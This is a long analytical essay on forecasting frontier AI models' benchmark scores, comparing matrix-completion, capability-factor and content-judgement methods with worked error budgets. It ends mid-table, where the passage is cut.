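BenchPress's median error of 4.63 points, less than half that of predicting each benchmark's average, comes from a test that hides half of each model's known scores. On the larger August 2026 matrix the error was 4.43, so the result isn't peculiar to one set of data. (GPT-5.5 did better in the same test when it could see the real names of the models and benchmarks.)

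Many predictions miss by much more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time, and these were about 27 points wide. The researchers can partly identify the more reliable predictions in advance from how much different methods disagree and how much data supports each cell. For the 20% of predictions that looked most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. Predicting which models score highest is harder. When BenchPress filled in the hidden part of a benchmark's ranking, its predicted top 10% typically contained 72% of the models that actually belonged there.

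The test on 27 new models is closer to forecasting, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released before the one being predicted. The new models range from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The median error was 9.20 points with one randomly chosen score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the matrix. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the eleven real errors, reported as 0.5 points. A typical model in the experiment has 34 scores, and its median with ten revealed falls between the seventh and eighth smallest of 24 real errors. The distortion is much smaller for models with many scores. The three models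 with more than 60 scores had reported errors of 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points with ten revealed, which are probably a better guide to BenchPress's accuracy than 2.57.

The best-known result has a similar problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) can predict the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They again counted the revealed scores as zero errors, though these make up at most 420 of the 2,604 scores. More importantly, they chose the five benchmarks that gave the lowest error on the same scores they used to calculate the 3.93 points. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show how well the five would work on other data.

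### Why an empty column stays empty

All these tests predict new models' scores on benchmarks that already have scores from other models. Smola predicts scores on a benchmark only if at least two models in his training data have a score on it. When he used older models' scores to predict those of newer models in Epoch AI's data, he removed every benchmark released after the cutoff date. In the experiment with 27 new models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any hidden score for which BenchPress gave no finite prediction. This would presumably exclude any benchmark with no scores from earlier models.

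BenchPress minimises the squared errors on filled cells plus a penalty. If column $b$ is empty, its loadings $v_b$ appear only in the penalty term $\lambda \lVert v_b\rVert^2$, which is smallest when both loadings are zero. The exact solution for $v_b$ gives the same answer, since both of its sums are empty and the formula reduces to $(\lambda I)^{-1} \cdot 0 = 0$. Candès and Recht argued that any value would fit the data equally well, so the zeros come from the penalty and are not evidence that the benchmark's loadings really are zero.

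With the correction gone, only the model offset is left. BenchPress could still rank the existing models on the new benchmark by their general strength, which is a sensible guess because the general factor is so dominant. But without $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$, it can't turn that ranking into scores. For example, if the new benchmark has an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two models with offsets of 0.5 and 1 should score 62% and 73%. If the average logit is −4 and the standard deviation is the same, they should score 3% and 5%. The other columns provide no evidence for choosing between these forecasts.

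The matrix can't supply a new benchmark's general score level, and benchmarks differ too much for the typical level of existing ones to be a good substitute. On the HELM data, predicting the overall median score for every cell gave a median error of 19.31 points, compared with 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's own median and 2.87 for BenchPress. Knowing the benchmark's level therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the total improvement. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection of results, the three errors were 18.25, 7.00 and 2.89 points, and the benchmark's level accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

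Other methods have the same difficulty. Smola's formula needs the correlations between the new benchmark and the old ones, and calculating them requires scores on the new benchmark. Setting the unknown correlations to zero gives a prediction of $\hat z = 0$, the benchmark's average, which is also unknown. MatrixFormer might produce a reasonable ranking from the rest of each row, but it too works with standardised columns, so it needs the new benchmark's mean and spread to convert its output into scores.

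### How many scores a new column needs

A few launch results change the situation, and it is possible to calculate the minimum. With two capability factors, the logit of model $m$ on a new benchmark is $c_b + f_{m1}\ell_{b1} + f_{m2}\ell_{b2}$. If the older benchmarks have already determined the model's factors, the unknowns are one offset and two loadings. Three models with logits $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ give three equations:

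$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & f_{11} & f_{12}\\ 1 & f_{21} & f_{22}\\ 1 & f_{31} & f_{32}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} c_b\\ \ell_{b1}\\ \ell_{b2}\end{pmatrix}$$

These equations have a unique solution only if the three models, plotted by their two factors, do not lie on a straight line.

Suppose the launch results cover the small, medium and large versions of one model, which have general factors of 0, 1 and 2 and the same second factor, 0.5. The second loading then affects their scores only through the sum $c_b + 0.5\,\ell_{b2}$, so the three scores can't separate it from the offset, and different values of the loading fit them equally well. Those values give different forecasts for a model from another developer with a general factor of 1 and a second factor of −0.5. If the medium model scores 50%, the forecast for the other developer's model is 50%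 when the second loading is 0, 31% when it is 0.8 and 69% when it is −0.8.

Being slightly off the line helps little. If the medium model's second factor is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the equations have a unique solution, but small changes in the scores alter it greatly. For example, a change of testing software might raise the medium model's score from 50% to 55%. That increases the estimated second loading by 2, which can lower the forecast for the other developer's model from 50% to 12%. The ridge penalty limits such extremes in BenchPress by keeping the loadings small, but this also makes the forecast depend more on general strength and less on whatever is unusual about the new benchmark.

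BenchPress has four numbers to determine for each column, because the standard deviation $\sigma_b$ also sets how strongly scores respond to the model offset. It calculates $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ directly from the known scores, which is risky when there are few of them. With a single score, the standard deviation is zero and the method fails, although a single score is enough to place a new model. With two scores of 20% and 22%, the standard deviation is only about one percentage point, even if the full range of models would score from 5% to 90%. Saha and colleagues found a case of this in one of their data splits, where a benchmark had only two training scores and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. When Smola's formula used this score to predict others, its error for the whole split rose to 1.41, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer.

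Launch results are also unrepresentative because developers of a new benchmark usually run leading models. BenchPress treats the average of the known scores as the benchmark's average for all models. If the launch models all have offsets of about 1, then before the correction, BenchPress predicts that another model with an offset of 1 will score one standard deviation above them, even though it is no stronger. The correction can remove some of this error, but the penalty limits its size when only a handful of scores are known. A forecaster would do better to fit the offset and the general loading directly to the launch models' capability factors.

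### Tests with thinned-out columns

Several experiments by Zeng and Papailiopoulos come close to the situation of a new benchmark. In one, they set aside half of a benchmark's scores for testing and removed three quarters of the rest from the training data. The prediction error clearly rose across benchmarks. It also rose when they kept the benchmark's own scores but hid every other benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it. Benchmarks where models' scores vary widely were also harder to predict, because predictions can miss by more.

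Hiding all benchmarks in the same category, such as every other mathematics test, made no detectable difference, so a new benchmark's category, which is known on the day of release, doesn't seem to help BenchPress forecast its scores. Closely correlated benchmarks do help, but nobody can identify them until enough models have taken the new test.

Five launch results are too few to show which old benchmarks a new one correlates with. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could check have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with at least one other. But like Epoch AI, they required only five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks reach that level about 7% of the time. A forecaster who compares a new benchmark with a hundred unrelated old ones should therefore expect about seven such matches by chance. In the same data,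 GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, have a correlation of 0.99 across five leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the small and uniform sample and don't think the two tests measure the same thing.

The most relevant experiment varied the number of known scores in a column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each and set aside ten scores per benchmark for testing. They then revealed between 5 and 20 of that benchmark's remaining scores, leaving all other columns unchanged.

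| Known scores in the column | Median error (points) | Median width of 80% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.83 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 23.0 |

This is the best evidence that matrix completion can work with roughly as many scores as a new benchmark has at launch. The median error was only about one point higher with five known scores than with 20, and most of that difference was gone with ten. But with five known scores, an 80% interval was typically 32 points wide, so a prediction of 50% would mean roughly 34% to 66%.

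Predicting scores on a newly launched benchmark would probably be harder. The 23 benchmarks were popular enough to collect at least 30 scores each, so they must have been informative about a wide range of models. The known scores were also selected at random from models of very different strengths, and a benchmark's level and loadings are much easier to estimate from such a mix than from five similar frontier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos didn't test predicting later models' scores using only scores from models available at launch.

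Other results suggest that this would matter. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to predict scores for the newest third of their models, given three scores for each. It did worse when they fitted it to the oldest third than when they fitted it to the middle third. Predictions also got worse when they hid the models most similar to the target. A future frontier model may have no close match in the matrix, and it has no scores to calculate an offset from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that BenchPress is the wrong tool for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone. For that they recommend the scaling approach of Ruan and colleagues, which fits a curve relating capability to scores and extends it beyond the models already tested.

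## From launch results to a later frontier score: capability-factor models

A factor forecast needs a curve fitted to the launch results that converts capability into a score on the new benchmark. It also needs a projection of how capable the best model will be on a given future date.

### One scale for models and tests

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use about the simplest curve that stays between 0% and 100%:

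$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a score, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores rise with capability. Near the middle of the curve, one extra unit of capability adds about $25\,\alpha_b$ percentage points. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve a few of them needs only slightly more capability to solve most of them.

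The logit of the score is $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$, so this is a one-factor model in which the slope is the loading. In item response theory, psychologists apply a very similar formula to individual exam questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge one drawback of this choice, that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight.

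They use 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They drop models with three or fewer scores. They fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and usually finishes within seconds.

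The scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is shifted by the same number, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which leaves 253 numbers to estimate. A model's capability is then the logit of its predicted WinoGrande score. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. WinoGrande hardly separates the two models, but harder tests do, and the common scale combines results from all of these tests.

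In ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the model to nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical error was about ten percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did just as well, so the data don't show that the S-shape is right. The two shapes can give quite different forecasts for a benchmark whose launch scores are all low.

One comparison in the paper comes closer to predicting a new benchmark, because it uses a measure that isn't among the 38 benchmarks. This is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models they had in common with METR, then predicted the rest. The R squared was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise.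 A capability scale built from old tests can therefore predict results on a test outside it, at least when the line is fitted to a random selection of models of all ages and strengths.

Summarizing capability with a single number can make predictions less accurate. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks. It predicted four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, each from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 on scores with a variance of 1. For a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that would reduce a typical error of 10 points to about 9.2. With methods that use decision trees, one factor did better. The average gain with linear methods is probably not worth estimating two more loadings when a new benchmark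 has only five launch results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*Epoch impact report 2025* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of this scale that Epoch AI introduced in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores to get a value. Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In the paper's units, these models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points.

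For each benchmark in the index, Epoch AI also publishes a logistic curve that gives the expected score at any index value. A forecaster interested in an established benchmark can simply use that curve, but for a new one they have to fit it. Two launch results are the minimum. If the models have capabilities $C_1$ and $C_2$ and their scores have logits $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{C_2 - C_1}, \qquad D = C_2 - \frac{y_2}{\alpha}$$

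Suppose models with index values of 150 and 160 score 10% and 35% on a new test. The slope is then about 0.16 per index point and the difficulty about 164. If the best model a year later has an index value of 174, it should score $\sigma(0.16 \times 10)$, or 83%.

Ho and colleagues mention this use of their method only in a footnote, and they don't test it on any benchmark. They also warn that a single number doesn't capture some benchmarks, and suggest that extrapolating from such a benchmark's own scores may work better. That isn't possible for a newly launched benchmark.

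The index values are estimates. Claude Fable 5 had the highest value in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever new results arrive, so values can shift slightly even for AI models with no new scores. Some scores also come from developers, who may selectively publish flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards.

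An error that shifts every model's index value equally doesn't change the forecast. If every value were three points too high, the fitted difficulty would also be three points too high, and the two errors would cancel. The forecast depends on the gaps in index value among the launch models and between them and the future model.

### How fast the frontier moves

To project capability, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line through the models that were the most capable when they were released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The choice of benchmarks made little difference, since the median slope over 100 random selections was 0.54. The choice of period mattered more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42, and letting the slope change once gave 0.35 units a year before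 April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards.

The newest estimate for the index separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from earlier ones. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 14-point estimate is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The paper's 0.55 units equal about 13 index points, so the two estimates of the recent pace are close, although the older one averages over a slow period and a fast one.

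The straight-line shape of the trend is less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to early data and compared their predictions of later data, mainly over six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best predicted the index, METR's time horizon and a separate index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so the comparison doesn't settle how fast progress will be. On WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single line did best and there was no sign of acceleration, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. A forecaster who applies 14 points a year to a new test assumes the test will benefit from recent training methods as much as mathematics and programming have.

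The two-line trend also benefits from hindsight, because at the start of September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that date as a worst case and found that a projection made then would have "slightly underestimated" capabilities over the following year.

The index data suggest that the miss could have been large. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which includes releases up to February 2025, gives about 138 when extended to August 2025. GPT-5 reached 150, and the 12-point gap is about ten months of progress at the current pace. A line through only the five record-setting models available at the start of September 2024 would have reached 131, a miss of 19 points. That line is flatter because it starts with GPT-4, which no other model beat for nearly a year. A fit that included weaker models from early 2023 would have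 come closer, so the size of the error depends a great deal on where the forecaster starts the trend.

All of this error comes from projecting capability. The comparison uses index values based on the later models' actual scores on established benchmarks, and it doesn't involve any new benchmark's difficulty or slope. On a test with a slope of 0.16, a capability projection 12 points too low would produce a forecast of 50% when the true score was 87%.

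Forecasters can revise a projection when the pace of progress changes, but they may not recognise the change quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' procedure usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when the acceleration affected all models. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested the projection and the curve together by comparing six ways of predicting frontier scores from either a model's release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Two methods predict the score directly with a logistic curve. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with a logistic curve. The capability measure is either the first principal component of the benchmark scores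 or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The data covered 38 models on six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They computed the principal component without the benchmark they were predicting, using only data available at that point. They fitted the straight line to frontier models alone, but the logistic curve to all models, because they expected frontier and other models to follow the same relationship between capability and score.

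They first tested the curve by itself, using the later models' actual capability measures. The root-mean-square error was 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with the arena rating, on a scale where 1 is full marks. It was 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with the release date. Then they tested the whole procedure, counting errors only for models on the frontier:

| Capability measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
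|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In forecasts from the date, predicting a capability measure first reduced the error from 12.5 points to 9.5 or 8.2. This is the best direct evidence that a factor forecast can beat a curve fitted to the benchmark's scores by date. The extra step does not always help, since predicting the arena rating from compute made the error much worse. There were also few frontier models, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 may well be noise.

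The test doesn't reproduce the conditions of a benchmark launch. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of the principal component, so its scores didn't affect the capability measure, but they still fitted the logistic curve to earlier models' scores on the target. They estimated the curve's difficulty and slope from nine or ten models in the first round and nearly thirty in the last. The first round most closely resembles a launch, but the figures in the table average all three rounds. The models also varied more in strength than launch models usually do.

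The forecasts were also short. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones. They did not report how accurate it would have been to predict that each record would stay the same. On GPQA, all the models in their data scored between 23% and 38%, so a forecast of no change could not have been far wrong. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether an average error of 8.2 points is good.

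### Starting from training compute

Ruan and colleagues relate capability to training compute within each family of models. A developer who has trained two small versions of a model can project the capability of a larger one. A logistic curve, using three principal components instead of one, then converts that projection into a predicted score on another test. This is less useful to an outsider forecasting the frontier, because developers rarely publish the compute of their leading models and a line fitted to one family doesn't account for better training methods in the next.

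Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The main check used four tasks on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in performance: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. They found the predictions held up well. There seems to have been no independent check since.

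That check tested only the curve, not the projection, because Ruan and colleagues calculated each new model's capability from its actual scores on standard benchmarks. Their result is still encouraging for a forecaster who worries about extending a curve from weak models to strong ones. They fit the curves only to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and set an even lower limit for the arithmetic tasks. But they had up to 47 such models.

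Ruan and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of models that would suffice. In a related experiment on school mathematics problems, 12 models chosen for their variety gave roughly the same curves as all 47, and did much better than 12 chosen at random. They therefore recommend running a new benchmark on 10 to 20 models from selected families. Few benchmark developers do this at launch, though it would probably help forecasters more than adding another leading model to the results.

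*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reduces the data needed from each model family. It assumes that a model's skills depend on its size and amount of training data in the same way in every family, apart from a constant for how efficiently the family turns size and data into skill. One small model is usually enough to estimate the constant. The method predicted Llama 3 70B's scores on a code-completion test with reasonable accuracy, without using that model in the fit. But it needs model sizes and training data quantities, which leading developers mostly keep secret.

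### An error budget

The forecast of 83% in the example above combines a projected capability of 174 with a slope of 0.16 and a difficulty of 164. The table shows how much plausible errors in each part would change the forecast. The ranges are 90% intervals, and each row assumes everything else is correct.

| Source of error | Assumption | Score instead of 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The trend continues, and the next record is 4 points below it to 6 above | 72% to 93% |
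| Capability | The pace falls from 14 points a year to 6 | 58% |
| Difficulty and slope | Five launch models with index values from 150 to 160 | 50% to 96% |
| Difficulty and slope | Five launch models with index values from 140 to 160 | 64% to 93% |
| Elicitation | A simple setup at launch, the best public setup later | 94% |

The margins in the first row come from Epoch AI's projection. For 1 January 2027, about seven months after the last model in the fit, its trend line is at 170 and the 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 166 to 176. The margins would be somewhat wider a year ahead, and they hold only if no new development changes the pace, as reasoning models did.

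The rows for difficulty and slope use the standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted line. If $n$ launch models have capabilities $C_i$ with an average of $\bar C$, the standard error of the predicted logit at a future capability $C^*$ is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(C^* - \bar C)^2}{\sum_i (C_i - \bar C)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of a model from the curve. The ten-point error that Ho and colleagues found in cross-validation is equivalent to about 0.4 logits near the middle of the scale. With five models evenly spaced between 150 and 160, the second term is almost 30 times as large as the first. The uncertainty comes mainly from projecting far beyond a narrow group of models, and adding more models within the group helps only moderately. Ten models between 150 and 160 would give a range from 59% to 95%, whereas five models spread over twice the distance give 64% to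 93%. The wider spread has a practical limit, since a model with an index value of 140 would score only about 2% on this test, and logits that low are very noisy.

If errors in capability and in the curve are independent, the combined 90% range for the five closely spaced models is roughly 45% to 97%. Almost all of that width comes from the curve, so a better projection of AI progress would do little to improve such a forecast, at least while the trend holds. For an established benchmark with dozens of scores, the projection is instead the main source of error.

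Elicitation causes a different kind of error, because the launch results and the later record may come from different setups. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The difference is 1.2 logits, which on the example benchmark corresponds to 7.5 index points, or about half a year of progress. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, one for simple setups and one for the best public ones. A forecaster with only launch results has to guess how much effort went into them and how much testers will add later.

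A faulty evaluation setup can also distort the curve. In the leaderboard data that Pimpale and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores 38%. The cause is probably an error in how the leaderboard extracted the newer model's answers, since the model almost certainly didn't lose the ability to do mathematics. One such score has a limited effect on a curve fitted to 38 models, but it could reverse the slope of one fitted to five launch results.

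The old benchmarks may also introduce bias. If developers train their models to do well on popular tests, a capability estimated from those tests will be too high for a test that nobody has trained for. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from benchmarks they don't report. This equals between two and three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

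## The case for judging the test itself

The statistical methods all need scores on a new benchmark before they can estimate how hard it is, but a person can estimate this without scores by reading the benchmark. On release day its makers usually publish a description, some sample tasks and the scoring rule. A reader can learn from these what a model has to do, which tools it may use, how many answers it can choose from and roughly how long the work would take a person. The score matrix contains none of this information, and its column for the new benchmark is empty or has only a few launch results.

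Most of BenchPress's advantage over guessing the same score everywhere comes from knowing each benchmark's general level, so a judge who could estimate that level from the questions would supply most of what the matrix lacks. The questions also give evidence about the slope of the capability curve, since a reader can see whether the tasks are about equally hard or range from homework to research. Five closely spaced launch models give a very poor estimate of the slope, so even a rough judgement could help.

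### What forecasters look for

In a survey by the online publication AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, including the best scores on five benchmarks. Some explained their reasoning, and Epoch AI read these explanations, which give a good picture of how people judge a test.

Many forecasters asked what kind of work the tasks involve. OSWorld tests whether a model can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Forecasters who expected fast progress saw these as engineering problems that developers could solve with more time. Those who expected slow progress thought the tasks required vision, which language models tend to struggle with. Epoch AI thinks the second group overrated this obstacle, because a model can do much of OSWorld without a graphical interface. That probably wasn't widely known at the time, but forecasters could have found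 out by working through the tasks, which is a good reason to examine a test closely.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The most optimistic forecasters pointed out that such tasks give quick feedback, expected developers to optimise for them and thought that training models to reason would help. Some people predicted scores above the highest possible average, which is 1.82 on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The survey's background material included the maximum for each problem, but Epoch AI suspects that these forecasters hadn't considered the limit.

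Forecasters also considered how AI companies would treat the test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. Several forecasters argued that scores would rise quickly because companies work specifically to raise them. For Cybench, they argued that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, so both erred in the direction of the argument. Two misses don't show that such arguments are worthless, and Epoch AI still considers the ones about SWE-bench Verified broadly right. But they are guesses about how companies will behave, and reading the test doesn't make them much more reliable.

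Errors in the questions limit how high a score can go. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves everything correctly will score about 92%. Epoch AI estimates that SWE-bench Verified has an error rate of 5% to 10%, and some forecasters predicted a score of around 90%, close to the resulting limit. The record at the end of the year was 81%. Together, the models that Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems, so most of the gap between the record and those predictions came from problems that the best model missed but another model solved.

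These considerations mostly indicate whether a score will rise quickly or slowly, and a forecaster still has to turn that into a number. Epoch AI couldn't see how the people who expected Cybench to be hard arrived at their percentages.

### A forecast from difficulty levels

FrontierMath seemed to offer a way to get a number. Roughly 25% of its problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level. In May 2025 the author of Epoch AI's analysis expected the record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and in retrospect considers that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The argument is that if models can solve the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate ones, but hardly any of the research ones, the score should be close to

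$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$$

The result was 40.7%. The calculation assumes that a model which has reached graduate level solves nearly every problem up to that level and none above it. A hypothetical model that solved 75% of the undergraduate problems, 40% of the graduate ones and 8% of the research ones would also score about 41%. In that case, the levels would still be in the right order, but they would separate the problems much less sharply.

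There are good reasons to expect this. A level such as "graduate" largely describes what a person must have studied before attempting a problem. A language model has been trained on textbooks from every field, so it is less likely to fail for lack of background. It may fail on an undergraduate problem because the calculation is long or the trick unusual. It can also get credit for a problem it hasn't really solved, because FrontierMath checks only the final answer. According to the analysis, a model can sometimes guess that answer from an informal argument, without the proof that would make the problem hard for a mathematician.

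Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest whose results are consistent with this. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined. The teams evidently solved different problems, as expected if difficulty for people depends on which fields they know.

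The levels are also vague. The 2025 argument places the top quarter of the problems at research level, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest problems in the first three tiers as suitable for an advanced graduate student and uses "research-level" only for a fourth tier. A problem at a modest level may still take a long time to solve, since a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

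Mistakes in the problems may explain even more of the miss. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42%. If errors made it impossible to get credit for a third of the problems, a model that solved three quarters of the rest would score 50%. If they did so for 42%, it would score about 44%, close to the actual result. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors were equally common at every level and that no model ever matched a wrong answer in the key. Still, the forecast's error may have come more from flaws in the test than from a wrong estimate of the models' mathematical ability. Reading the problems would have done little to improve the forecast, because expert mathematicians had already vetted them.

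For Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see which it could solve at least once. The limit in the title is consistent with a third of the problems being faulty, but equally consistent with those problems just being too hard.

The 2025 analysis had a second mistake that was unrelated to levels. Its author admits giving too much weight to the jump in the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%, which OpenAI's o3 achieved within a month of the benchmark's release. The 25% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, while the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%.

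### Predictions from a description

One forecast about one test can't establish how good people's judgement is. Park and colleagues tested judgement on a much larger scale by having language models predict scores from anonymised descriptions. They collected 2,290 scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each score, a language model drew on the papers that introduced and used the test to describe the task, data source, scoring and prompting method, leaving out the test's name and all results. The researchers checked 60 descriptions by hand, and none revealed the score.

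GPT-5's average error of about 15 points hardly depended on whether the test was new. For results from 2025 it was 15.1 points when the same paper had introduced the test and 14.7 when the test was already established. The researchers also had GPT-5 predict 79 newly published results before search engines had indexed the papers. It was off by 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. So GPT-5 wasn't just remembering published scores. (Before the paper itself was searchable, GPT-5 also predicted the average error the paper would report. It said 16.0, and the actual figure was 14.7.)

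In a small comparison, people predicted scores less accurately than GPT-5. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, only about two points better than guessing the average, and GPT-5's error on the same scores was lower. Experienced forecasters who could see sample questions might do better, but these 140 predictions by specialists are a reason not to expect too much from a quick reading.

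GPT-5 was better at ranking tests by difficulty. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same dataset under identical conditions, GPT-5 picked the harder part far more often than chance, and even more often when the true scores were far apart. This suggests that a forecaster could ask which older benchmarks are easier than the new one and which are harder, then use their results to estimate a score.

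About a third of GPT-5's 100 largest errors came from staying too close to the score that random guessing would give. Another third came from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps. If a task has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 60% of such tasks, but one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only about 35%. A judge who reads such a task and finds every step easy will probably expect too high a score. Many new benchmarks consist of long tasks for agents, so this weakness is likely to matter more now than it did for the tests in the study.

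An error of 15 points also represents more progress at low scores than at middling ones. On the last section's example benchmark, which has a slope of 0.16 per index point, going from 50% to 65% takes about three months at the frontier's recent pace, while going from 2% to 17% takes about a year. Benchmark designers often aim for low scores at launch, so an error that looks tolerable on average could shift the forecast date of a given score by many months.

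The biggest limitation is that GPT-5 was predicting the scores of two older models whose abilities were already well known. A forecaster who wants next year's record has to predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet. Judging a new benchmark's content helps estimate how known models will score on it, but not how capable a future model will be, so a forecast based on content needs a projection of capability just as much as a factor forecast does.

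### What a model remembers

Language models can also use other models' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared GPT-5.5 with BenchPress on the same hidden scores. For each hidden score, they gave GPT-5.5 the scores on that benchmark of the five other models whose known results correlated most closely with the target model's. They tested prompts with and without the real names of the models and benchmarks.

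| Predictor | Real names shown | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 |
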